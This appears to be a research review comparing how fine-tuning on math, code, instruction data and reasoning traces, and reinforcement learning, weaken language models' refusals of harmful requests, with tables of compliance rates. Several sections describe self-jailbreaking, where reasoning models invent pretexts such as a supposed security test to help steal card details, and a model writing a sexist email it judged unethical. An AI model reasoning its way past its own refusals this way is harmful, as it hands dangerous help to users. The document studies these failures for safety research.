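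There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. The usual-format runs used each dataset in full, but the rewritten ones used a random 1%, so the amount of data changed along with the form. For PIQA, 1% is about 161 examples, or about five weight updates at the reported batch size of 32, which is surprisingly little training for a 64-point rise. The author of the answers also changed, because a model wrote the new versions.

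Rewriting the mathematics data had a much smaller effect, but this result is hard to interpret because one percent of GSM8K is only about 75 problems, or two or three updates. A longer run on rewritten problems might weaken refusals more. The experiment shows that form can matter a great deal, but not that it explains the whole gap between GSM8K and Alpaca.

### What might make instruction data more damaging

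Eiras and colleagues think that instruction data teaches a model to put following requests ahead of safety, and that fixed tasks may not teach this because their structure is so different. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate it.

Imitating another model's style does not explain the split. An OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca and Code-Alpaca, but people wrote those in Dolly, and Dolly weakened refusals about as much as Alpaca did.

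The tests may make task data look safer than it is. AdvBench requests are mostly short commands, as are many Alpaca requests. AdvBench will therefore detect a model that has learned to comply with commands, but it may miss one that has learned to answer anything resembling a word problem. Lyu and colleagues found some evidence for this using harmful requests disguised as word problems. Nobody has tried such requests on the 138 models in the grid, so the low GSM8K figures show only that refusals of ordinary harmful requests survived, not that training on math is safe.

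### Two further comparisons of math with other data

*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, one of two 2026 papers with that name) provides a useful check with a different math dataset. It is mainly about filtering out risky training examples, but for comparison Wu and colleagues also trained models after removing a random 20% of each dataset. These runs show how the datasets differ without targeted filtering. They used LoRA, made one pass over the data and removed safety-related examples from all four datasets beforehand.

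The math dataset was MathInstruct, which combines several collections of problems. Some of its solutions are worked out in words and others as programs. The table gives harmful compliance, in percent, on HEx-PHI and then on HarmBench.

| Model | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | MathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 59.1 / 70.2 | 61.8 / 73.1 | 48.2 / 58.4 | 2.7 / 4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5 / 36.8 | 27.2 / 34.8 | 29.8 / 37.7 | 11.4 / 8.1 |
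| Gemma-2-27B | 41.8 / 49.2 | 42.3 / 49.8 | 28.1 / 43.9 | 2.3 / 5.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.1 / 29.3 | 22.7 / 29.3 | 31.3 / 43.6 | 1.7 / 2.9 |

Math has the lowest rate in every row, usually by a wide margin, and the rates for code are close to or above those for the general datasets. This closely matches the grid and suggests that the grid's low rates for math are not specific to GSM8K, since MathInstruct draws on a wider range of problems and solutions.

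But Wu and colleagues do not report rates for the models before fine-tuning, so the 11.4% rate for Qwen3-4B might reflect a small loss of refusals or none at all. The datasets also differ in size, so one pass over each was not the same amount of training. Still, neither problem could easily explain the gap between a rate near 60% and one near 3%.

Asif and Amiri (2026) got quite different results in *RefusalGuard*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on GSM8K, MedQA and OpenOrca, and tested it on harmful requests from AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench. They also trained Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K.

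| Model and training data | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 35.0% | 33.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenOrca | 37.0% | 34.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 42.0% | 39.0% | 46.0% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports 7% for the same Llama model before fine-tuning. By these figures, math, medical questions and general instructions all do a lot of damage and barely differ from one another, so there is no split between instruction-style and task-style data.

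This contradicts the grid, in which the same Llama model fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests after GSM8K and 1.0% to 1.4% after MedQA. The gap of more than 30 points is too large to be sampling error. Asif and Amiri don't report the learning rate or number of training steps for these runs, which makes the cause hard to find. They may have used a much higher learning rate or many more steps than Cao and colleagues did. A large enough change to a model's weights could damage its refusals whatever the data, and could hide any difference between datasets.

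The grid deserves more weight because Cao and colleagues publish the result of every run, repeat each with three seeds and check all the answers with a second judge. The MathInstruct runs also show the same pattern. But given the disagreement, a customer can't assume that GSM8K will leave Llama-3.1-8B's refusals intact under all settings.

### Why the 2024 and 2026 results may disagree

He et al. (2024) reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 56.3% of harmful requests after training on 100 math examples from Alpaca, and 41.0% after training on 100 GSM8K problems. The Alpaca figure may not conflict with the newer results. Those examples have checkable answers, like task data, but they also have the varied requests and short, direct replies of instruction data. It isn't clear which group they belong in, so their effect can't be firmly predicted from the split between task and instruction data.

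The GSM8K figure is a real conflict, and several differences between the experiments could explain it.

The starting model clearly matters, but its age alone doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of results. Llama-2 is much older than the models in the grid, and its refusals might be easier to damage. But Eiras and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on all 7,473 GSM8K training problems and measured 0% on Harmful Instructions, so an old model is not enough to produce the 41.0%. OLMo-2-13B shows that a newer model isn't always safe either.

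He and colleagues made five passes over 100 examples, while Cao and colleagues made a single pass over 1,600. Cao and colleagues also tested one seed of each LoRA run in the grid partway through training, which partly shows the effect of a shorter run. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 updates, the same number of updates as in the 2024 runs. The median rise was 18 points after 50 updates and 22 at the end. In the runs that kept refusal, nearly all of them on GSM8K or MedQA, the median rise was zero throughout. So there is no sign that training on GSM8K typically weakens refusal early and then restores it.

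Repetition is harder to rule out. Eiras and colleagues trained for more passes over PIQA in its usual format, and harmful compliance stayed at a similar level. Lyu and colleagues made six passes over all of GSM8K and measured at most 10.8% on AdvBench. But training on the same 100 problems five times may well affect a model differently from training on thousands of problems several times, and neither experiment tests that.

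He et al. trained all the weights. Cao et al. did this only with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and only on the three instruction-style datasets. In their tests, full training weakened refusals much more than LoRA did. In Llama-3.1-8B, average compliance after Alpaca rose from 46.9% with LoRA to 79.3% with full training, and after Code-Alpaca from 38.9% to 78.7%. In Qwen3-8B, it rose after Code-Alpaca from 28.4% to 62.1%.

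If full training does the same for math, it could explain much of the conflict, but nobody has compared full training and LoRA on GSM8K under otherwise equal conditions. The effect is also not universal. In the *DataShield* experiments, full training on Alpaca gave Qwen3-4B a HarmBench rate of 40.2%, against 39.0% with LoRA, and the difference for Gemma-3-12B was just as small. The two groups used different learning rates and numbers of steps, so the comparison between LoRA and full training probably depends on these settings.

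Differences in prompt template are the explanation with the most direct evidence. In the GSM8K runs of Lyu and colleagues, changing only the template moved compliance on DirectHarm4 by 46.5 points. The obedient-agent prompt of Eiras and colleagues raised compliance on Harmful Instructions by 45.4 points, also with GSM8K as the training data. Cao and colleagues used each model's own chat template, and the mildest result from Lyu and colleagues also came from a plain chat format. Template differences could therefore be large enough to account for the whole gap. Testing this would require rerunning the 2024 experiment under several templates.

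He et al. counted only answers that GPT-3.5 gave the top score, while the judge in the grid also counts partial help, which should raise its rates. A stricter judge in 2026 is therefore unlikely to explain the lower rates, although GPT-3.5 might have incorrectly scored the odd answers of a model trained on a hundred word problems. A second judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave almost the same rates for the GSM8K models in the grid. Scoring the 2024 answers with a modern judge would be an easy way to settle this point, but nobody has done it.

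Several of these differences probably act together. Training all the weights on repeated passes over a small dataset, with an unfavourable template, could produce a large loss even if none of these factors would alone. The most useful experiment would train Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same GSM8K problems under both recipes, changing one setting at a time and using the same judge throughout.

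The newer evidence is the better guide to ordinary fine-tuning on short math solutions because it covers more models, larger training sets and a more common training method. The evidence that math weakens refusal more than general data does now comes mainly from one older model and from settings that few customers would choose.

### Short solutions and long reasoning traces

None of this covers the kind of math corpus that developers use to train reasoning models. The Qwen3 models in the grid can write a long reasoning trace before they answer, but Cao and colleagues switched this off and trained the models on GSM8K solutions that are only a few lines long. The *DataShield* runs cut off every training example at 2,048 tokens, and many reasoning traces are much longer.

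Cao and colleagues also applied their LoRA recipe to a model that reasons before it answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but left it out of their conclusions about refusal. Before fine-tuning, the model finished its reasoning for 249 of the 288 harmful requests, and 44% of its final answers were already compliant. After training on the instruction-style datasets, it almost stopped reasoning, so the judges were comparing direct answers with answers that followed a long chain of reasoning. A change in the compliance rate could therefore reflect the lost reasoning as much as a change in the model's tendency to refuse.

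## The case that reasoning traces matter more than subject matter

Some researchers think training a model to write long reasoning traces weakens its refusals, whatever the traces are about. On this view, a model that has learned to work through problems at length will work through a harmful request the same way.

In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, In, Kim and colleagues (2026) give one reason to expect reasoning traces to matter more than subject matter. Traces for math and code usually begin by restating the problem and then solve it. They found that about 99% of the traces they checked from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, begin this way, and developers often use DeepSeek-R1's traces to train smaller models. The pattern has no step in which the model considers whether it should help. If this pattern is what weakens refusals, a math-only corpus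 and a mixed one should do similar damage, provided that both consist of long traces.

### Reasoning models trained on different subjects

The effect appears in models with very different training data. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave the StrongREJECT requests to nine released reasoning models and to the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models fulfilled 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the ordinary models.

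Of the nine, UniReason was trained on about 47,000 math problems, rStar-Coder on programming tasks, and the three s1.1 models on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems. All of them fulfilled most of the requests, so the effect doesn't require a math-only corpus or a large one.

Yong and Bach's exact rates depend on a low bar for harm. They had GPT-5 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted everything above 1, including mostly unhelpful answers that gave one useful detail. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, tested two of the same models, a Qwen and a Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Both fulfilled 29% of AdvBench requests. On JailbreakBench, the rates were 45% and 33%. These rates are much lower than Yong and Bach's 60% to 95%, but still high for models of these families.

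Other comparisons show an effect in the same direction. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary chat models left 80% of adversarial requests unfulfilled, compared with 20% for versions that had learned from a stronger model's traces. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes a public collection of reasoning data, reports a harmful compliance rate of 36.8% for OpenThinker-7B, which was relatively low for models trained on that data.

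These results can't show which subject weakens refusals most, because the released models also differ in size and training method. UniReason, the math model, has 14 billion parameters and learned by reinforcement learning. rStar-Coder, the code model, has 0.6 billion, and Yong and Bach list its training method as unknown. The s1.1 models have 7 to 32 billion and learned by imitating written reasoning traces. If the code model complied more often than the math model, the cause could be the code data, the training method or the model's smaller size.

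The starting points are also uncertain for some models. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek did not build its R1-trained Qwen and Llama models from aligned versions. When these models are compared with an aligned Qwen or Llama, some of the refusals counted as lost may be ones they never learned. Nvidia's Nemotron, also among the nine, is a further-trained version of one of these models, so its rate reflects two rounds of reasoning training.

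### Self-jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, for example by pretending that the request is for a novel. Yong and Bach found that reasoning models often generate such a pretext themselves, which they call self-jailbreaking. In one of their examples, a user asks s1.1-7B for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The trace describes this as a problem, then raises the possibility that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, and the model helps. Nothing in the request suggests a security test. In other traces, the pretext is that the question is hypothetical, that the user is a student, or that the law may have an exception.

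Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find these sentences, after checking it against 250 traces they labelled by hand. It identified traces with self-jailbreaking at 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall. Between 20% and 60% of each model's harmful answers followed a trace with at least one such sentence.

The models usually recognised the harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace, and when asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe. Seven reasoning models tested by In and colleagues showed the same gap between recognition and behaviour. They detected harmful requests about as well as ordinary chat models but fulfilled far more of them.

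The excuses do not seem to be copied from the training data. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 data for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and did not find them. They also added self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B to harmful requests and gave the requests to aligned models, including some from other families. The added sentences bypassed those models' refusals too, so such sentences probably contribute to compliance in the original traces.

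Self-jailbreaking leaves 40% to 80% of the harmful answers unexplained. An example from In and colleagues shows a model complying without making an excuse. They told a small s1 model to check first whether a request was harmful, then asked it for a sexist email about a colleague. The model concluded in its trace that writing the email would be unethical, but wrote it anyway because the user had asked. Self-jailbreaking also can't explain the loss of refusals that Cao and colleagues measured after Alpaca training, because those models answered without a trace. It is probably one of several ways a model can lose refusals.

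### The same model with and without a trace

Qwen3 models use the same weights whether or not they write a reasoning trace. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) used this to test the effect of a trace without the differences that complicate comparisons between released models. Yan, Xu and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models 300 requests from ten of the HEx-PHI categories, had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 1 to 5, and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful.

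| Model | Trace on | Trace off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% |

Every model complied more often with the trace on. The same was true on 200 HarmBench requests, where the gap for Qwen3-32B was larger (30.2% with a trace and 4.5% without).

This is good evidence that writing a trace makes these models more likely to comply. It is weaker evidence about training data, because the models had already learned to reason and their developers may have given the two modes different safety training. Finding out what reasoning data does to refusals requires training models on it.

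### Eight models trained on reasoning data

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on three math datasets, using LoRA. MATH401 has 401 bare calculations, such as 4.8903 × 3.4272, with no worked steps. MATH500 has 500 problems from algebra, geometry and other topics, with solutions. GSM8K has more than 7,400 word problems. For a fourth dataset, a model replaced each GSM8K question with one that needs no reasoning. For example, in a story where Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, the question might change from how many clips she sold in total to what she sold. The answer, "clips", only has to be copied from the story.

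The table gives the change in harmful compliance on HEx-PHI, in percentage points. The first four models are dense, meaning they use the whole network for every token, and the others are mixtures of experts.

| Model | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8K | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.2 | +10.5 | +8.7 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | +1.5 | −0.6 | +5.8 | −0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.6 | +2.5 | +11.3 | +7.2 |
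| OLMo2-1B | −4.7 | −3.7 | +0.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.4 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −3.7 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −5.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +4.0 | +4.8 | +14.2 | +13.3 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −2.4 | −4.4 | −0.4 | −4.4 |

Yan and colleagues report average changes of +0.94 points for MATH401, +0.96 for MATH500 and +4.96 for GSM8K. The first two each equal about three requests out of 300, and both turn negative without Qwen3-4B. The GSM8K average is probably above zero, but the spread across models gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 10 points, and four of the eight models barely changed.

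This fits reasonably well with the larger grid from Cao and colleagues, although the vulnerable models are different. The exception in that grid was OLMo-2-13B, while the small OLMo2-1B hardly changed here. Yan and colleagues also trained longer on GSM8K, with about 700 weight updates rather than 200, which may explain why they found moderate rises in more models.

### Whether harder problems do more damage

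Yan and colleagues conclude from the three averages that harder problems weaken refusals more, perhaps because they make a model reason in more varied ways. They label MATH401 easy, MATH500 intermediate, and GSM8K hard, because GSM8K problems take several steps.

By most standards, GSM8K is easier than MATH500, which includes number theory and precalculus. In the comparison by Kini and colleagues, the ordinary chat models solved 70.7% of GSM8K problems and 49.8% of MATH500 problems. With the datasets in that order, the average changes are +0.94, +4.96 and +0.96, which show no trend.

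Qwen3-4B shows the reverse of the claimed trend. Its compliance rose most after training on MATH401 and least after training on GSM8K. This also fits poorly with the view that traces cause the damage, since MATH401 answers contain no written reasoning.

The amount of training is a simpler explanation for GSM8K's higher average. At the reported batch size and number of passes, the models received about 90 weight updates on MATH401, 110 on MATH500 and 700 on GSM8K. A fair test of difficulty would use the same number of problems and updates for each dataset.

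### Logic, common sense and copying

Two datasets outside mathematics give better support to the view that subject matters little. PrOntoQA contains logic problems about invented creatures ("Each zumpus is an impus") with written proofs. StrategyQA asks common-sense questions, such as whether mixed martial arts is totally original from the Roman Colosseum games. Yan and colleagues trained the four dense models on each and measured these average changes, in percentage points:

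| Test | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | +6.5 | +5.8 | +3.1 |
| HarmBench | +5.6 | +10.3 | +5.2 |

Training on invented logic weakened refusals about as much as training on math word problems on one test and nearly twice as much on the other, with roughly a third as many examples. In these results, math was not especially effective at weakening refusals.

The StrategyQA result is harder to explain by reasoning traces. In the example that Yan and colleagues print, the model must answer only true or false. If the training answers had that form, they contained no written reasoning, yet the model's HarmBench compliance rose almost as much after training on them as after training on GSM8K.

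The copying data was meant to show whether reasoning is responsible or whether any fine-tuning on similar text would do the same. On average, compliance changed by −0.05 points after copying and +5.27 after the original GSM8K. (The second figure is above 4.96 because the paper lists slightly different results for two models in this comparison.)

The average of −0.05 reflects large changes in both directions. Compliance rose by 7.2 points in Mistral-7B and 13.3 in the related Mixtral-8x7B, and fell in the other six models. Most of the rise in these two models after training on GSM8K therefore also occurred without any reasoning in the data.

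Even so, all eight models complied more after training on the original GSM8K than on the copying version. That would be unlikely by chance, so something about the original answers does matter. It could be the reasoning, but it could also be the length or style, since the copying answers are much shorter and have a different author.

### Shortcuts in the reasoning

Yan and colleagues suspect that particular habits of reasoning do most of the damage. They had GPT-4o-mini look for questionable reasoning in Qwen3-4B's responses to math problems and harmful requests, and grouped the results into three "effort-minimising" patterns:

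- Confirmatory reasoning: the model looks for support for its first answer without rechecking it.
- Heuristic reliance: it falls back on a familiar pattern or an untested assumption.
- Instruction deviation: it settles for doing only part of the task.

The idea is that a model which has learned to skip checks in mathematics may also skip checking whether a request is harmful.

They first tested this without training, by starting the model's response with a sentence that either encouraged or discouraged a reasoning pattern. For confirmatory reasoning, Mistral-7B's harmful compliance was 50.8% when the sentence encouraged the pattern and 27.0% when it discouraged it. The average gap across all models and patterns was about 10 points, but not every model followed the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rates were 2.0% when the pattern was encouraged and 9.0% when it was discouraged, the reverse of the prediction.

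For the training experiment, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit long model-written traces for GSM8K problems into two versions of similar length, one with the shortcut patterns added and one with them removed, while keeping the answers correct. After training on the traces with shortcuts, compliance rose in all eight models, by 0.3 to 36.0 points and about 15 on average. After training on the traces without them, compliance fell in five models, rose by 1 point or less in two, and rose by 29.2 points in Mixtral-8x7B, which was again the exception.

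This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the trace view, in which any long reasoning weakens refusals. The two sets of traces covered the same problems at similar length, but in most models only the set with shortcuts weakened refusals much. The cause, whatever it is, has to do with the kind of reasoning in the traces.

But the edits may have added more than laziness. The behaviours they were based on include fabrication and attempts to game an evaluation, so some of the edited traces may read like mild misconduct. If the damage resembles the wider misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code, the result is weak evidence about ordinary reasoning data.

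Yan and colleagues also don't report a run on the unedited traces, so it isn't clear whether normal math traces contain enough shortcuts to matter. No one has compared how common these shortcuts are in math, code and science traces. If they are more common in one subject, training on that subject could do more damage even though the subject itself is not the cause.

### Mixed traces compared with math-only solutions

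In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing mixed and math-only data. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for three passes over 10,000 examples from each of two corpora.

AM-DeepSeek is a mixed corpus. By a keyword count, 55% of the examples are math, 31% are code and 34% are general reasoning, with some examples in more than one group. Every answer has a reasoning trace between special markers, and the average length is 2,408 tokens. MetaMathQA is a math-only corpus with step-by-step solutions but no such markers.

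Before training, the model fulfilled 30 of the 300 HEx-PHI requests (10.00%). It fulfilled 61 after the mixed traces (20.33%) and 38 after MetaMathQA (12.67%). The gap between the two trained models is 23 requests, or 7.7 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.203\times 0.797}{300}+\frac{0.127\times 0.873}{300}}\approx 0.030$$

or 3.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 13.6 points. The gap between the MetaMathQA model and the starting model is only eight requests, or 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6. MetaMathQA may have had no effect on refusals at all.

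Errors by the judge add little to this uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues scored several sets of answers six times with GPT-4o-mini, and only four or five of the 300 verdicts in each set changed. Random variation in training is a bigger concern, because they trained with a single seed. If results vary between seeds as much as they did for Cao and colleagues, a different seed could shrink the 7.7-point gap considerably.

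The mixed corpus did more damage than the math-only one, which appears to be the opposite of what He and colleagues found in 2024. But the two corpora also differed in answer format, and Zhu and colleagues say that their comparison does not isolate the effect of mathematics or of response length. The amount of text probably differed a lot too, since the mixed examples total about 24 million tokens.

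Training on MetaMathQA also made the model worse at reasoning. The model's accuracy fell from 4.2% to 0.4% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 29.7% to 24.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. MetaMathQA is therefore a poor stand-in for the math data that developers use to train reasoning models.

A better comparison would need no new data, because AM-DeepSeek already contains about 5,500 math examples in the same format as the rest. Training one model on those examples and another on an equal amount of mixed text from the same corpus would come much closer to isolating the effect of subject matter.

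### Harmful answers that follow a trace

In the models trained on AM-DeepSeek, nearly all the harmful answers came after a reasoning trace. Qwen2.5-3B never used the trace markers before training. Afterwards it opened a trace for 46% of the HEx-PHI requests. Of the answers that followed a trace, 41.7% were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the answers without one, so 58 of the 61 harmful answers came after a trace.

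The 7-billion-parameter version of the model behaved similarly. After mixed training, it complied with 76 of 300 harmful requests, up from 40, and 71 of the 76 harmful answers followed a trace. Across the two models, 67% of the traces that led to harmful answers mentioned safety or ethics, and over 90% presented the answer as helping the user. This looks a lot like the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach describe.

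The association may exaggerate how much the trace itself contributes. A model that is about to refuse can apologise and stop, so it may open a trace mainly when it is already likely to comply. In another run, Zhu and colleagues added a penalty during training that limited changes to the model's internal representation of refusal. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model opened a trace for every request but fulfilled only 10%, the same share as before training. A model can therefore learn to reason at length about harmful requests without becoming more likely to fulfil them.

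### Runs in which compliance did not rise

Training on AM-DeepSeek raised harmful compliance in only two of the six runs that Zhu and colleagues report. The table shows how many of the 300 HEx-PHI requests each model fulfilled.

| Starting model | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10,000 | 30 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 40 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, first run | 24,000 | 21 | 19 |
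| Qwen2.5-14B, second run | 10,000 | 21 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24,337 | 38 | 15 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24,337 | 102 | 92 |

The Ministral result is weak evidence that refusals survived, because training seems to have damaged the model's general abilities. Its accuracy fell from 41.5% to 19.0% on GPQA and from 26.3% to 2.9% on AIME 2024. It may fail to help with harmful requests because it has become bad at most tasks. Gemma is better evidence, because it lost some accuracy on competition math but none on GPQA, and it fulfilled fewer than half as many harmful requests as before.

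The two Qwen2.5-14B runs are the most informative, since the model stayed capable and its refusals held. They also seem to contradict Yong and Bach, whose s1.1-14B fulfilled at least 60% of requests. That model also came from Qwen2.5-14B and was trained on only 1,000 traces. Different requests and a lower threshold for harm explain some of the gap between about 5% and 60%, but probably not all of it.

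A more likely explanation is that one model reasoned during the test and the others did not. Zhu and colleagues found that their 14-billion-parameter models almost never began a reasoning trace after training, whereas Yong and Bach set the reasoning length to 500 tokens for the models they tested. If so, a model trained on traces could seem safe when tested without reasoning, yet comply with many of the same requests once a user or developer turns reasoning on.

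## Whether the ranking of domains holds under reinforcement learning

Most of the training comparisons so far used SFT, in which the model imitates written answers. Developers of reasoning models now do much of their math and code training with RLVR, which could change the ranking of domains. In the one reinforcement learning comparison that separates several domains, models trained on general chat data again comply with harmful requests most often, and math training changes compliance little. But those models had no refusal training. In models that had been trained to refuse, RLVR on math weakened refusals only slightly, and the gap between math and code was small.

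### Why RLVR might change a model less

OLMo 3's developers used a variant of a common reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of attempts at each problem. In the version that *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, describes, each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

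If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on its own attempts, which are text it was already fairly likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on someone else's solution raises the probability of every token in it, including phrasing and layout that the model would rarely have chosen. If this extra change contributes to the loss of refusals, RLVR should damage refusals less than SFT on the same problems.

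Many versions of RLVR also subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model, with a coefficient β that sets its strength. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q(t) is the starting model's probability for a token t and p(t) is the trained model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

For a model that chooses between two tokens, a shift from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a divergence of about 0.02, and a shift from 50/50 to 90/10 gives about 0.37. OLMo 3's developers left out the penalty on this divergence but limited the size of each update.

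### OLMo 3 models trained on different domains

OLMo 3 RL-Zero is a family of 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without chat training first. Four were each trained on one domain, and a fifth on a mix of all four. Latif and colleagues tested all five and the base model on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. They collected one answer per request and had a Claude model judge it. They also scored the SORRY-Bench answers with that benchmark's own judge, which has a lower threshold for counting an answer as compliant.

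| Model | What earns a reward | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| General chat | A high quality score from another model | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| Math | A final answer that matches the reference | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| Code | A program that passes test cases | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Mix | All four kinds | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
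| Instruction following | An answer that meets every stated constraint | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |

General chat has the highest rate in every column, which resembles the SFT results of Cao and colleagues, where general instruction data weakened refusals far more than math word problems did. But the base model here had no refusal training, so none of these runs can measure the loss of trained refusals. A base model may give no harmful help simply because it continues the text in some useless direction, and training it to answer users properly will raise its harmful compliance.

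The general chat run also differs from the math run in how its answers were rewarded. Its prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, an instruction dataset and college-level exam questions. No program can check most answers to such prompts, so Qwen3 32B scored them, which means the run was not, strictly speaking, RLVR. The judge prompt printed in *Olmo 3* lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, level of detail and obedience to the user's instructions, but not safety. If the training prompts included harmful requests, helpful answers to them could score well. The run's high rate may come from the reward as much as from the data.

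The instruction-following run has the lowest rates, but it isn't necessarily the safest. The RL-Zero model may give less harmful help partly because it gives less help of any kind. Its training prompts contained up to five constraints that a program could check, such as a word limit, and an answer that met them all earned the full reward regardless of its quality. In a related run on a later OLMo 3 model, training on such constraints alone improved instruction following but lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. Counting explicit refusals separately from useless answers would show how much of the low rate is due to useless answers.

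The math model stayed close to the base model, with a rate 3.9 points lower on SORRY-Bench and 3.8 points higher on AILuminate. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard errors of these gaps are 3.3 and 2.0 points, so neither gap is clearly different from zero. The prompt format could also explain gaps of this size. Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to continue and the trained models a chat template. The RL-Zero models had been trained with simple prompts written for each domain, not with plain text or the usual chat template.

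The order of math and code depends on the judge. Under the Claude judge, math's rate was 9.4 points higher than code's on SORRY-Bench and 6.4 points higher on AILuminate, more than sampling error would explain. Under SORRY-Bench's own judge, code's rate was 3.2 points higher than math's on the same SORRY-Bench requests. Each domain also had only one training run, so some of the gap could come from random variation in training.

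### The mixed run

The four single-domain rates on SORRY-Bench have an unweighted average of 31.7%, while the model trained on the mix had a rate of 20.2%. On AILuminate, the average is 36.3% and the mix had 25.8%. This might suggest that combining domains protects a model in some way that no single domain does.

An unweighted average is the right comparison only if each domain had an equal share of the mix. If instruction following supplied two thirds of the training and the other three domains split the rest equally, the weighted average would be 19.8%, almost exactly the mixed model's 20.2%. The shares could also have been much more even, as in the larger mix for OLMo 3's Think model, where math and instruction following each supplied 29% of the prompts, code 22% and general chat 20%. With those shares, the weighted average would be 30.1%, well above the mixed model's rate. Without the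 actual shares for RL-Zero, the gap is very weak evidence that variety helps.

Even with the weights, there is no strong reason to expect the effects of different rewards to average out. A model may learn to write to satisfy the constraint checker after seeing only a few such prompts, so a small share of them could lower the result for the whole mix. *Olmo 3* also reports that the mixed run improved less in each domain than the single-domain runs did, so the models had not learned the same things to the same degree.

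### Reinforcement learning on OLMo 3 models that already refuse

The Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 are better evidence on refusals, because both had an imitation stage and a preference stage before reinforcement learning. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts in Instruct's imitation stage came from three safety datasets. Reinforcement learning for both versions mixed math, code, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

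| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After preference optimisation | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Reinforcement learning did not clearly weaken refusals in either Think or Instruct. Three of the four compliance rates fell, and the fourth rose by 0.9 points, well within sampling error. The largest change was a drop of 4.6 points for Think on SORRY-Bench, with a standard error of about 2. Preference optimisation had raised all four rates by 2 to 4 points, even though about a tenth of Instruct's prompts at that stage were safety prompts.

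The Instruct and Think runs also rewarded general chat answers with a quality score from another model, but their rates stayed far below the 55.7% of the RL-Zero run on general chat. The starting model probably explains most of that difference, although general chat was only part of the Instruct and Think training.

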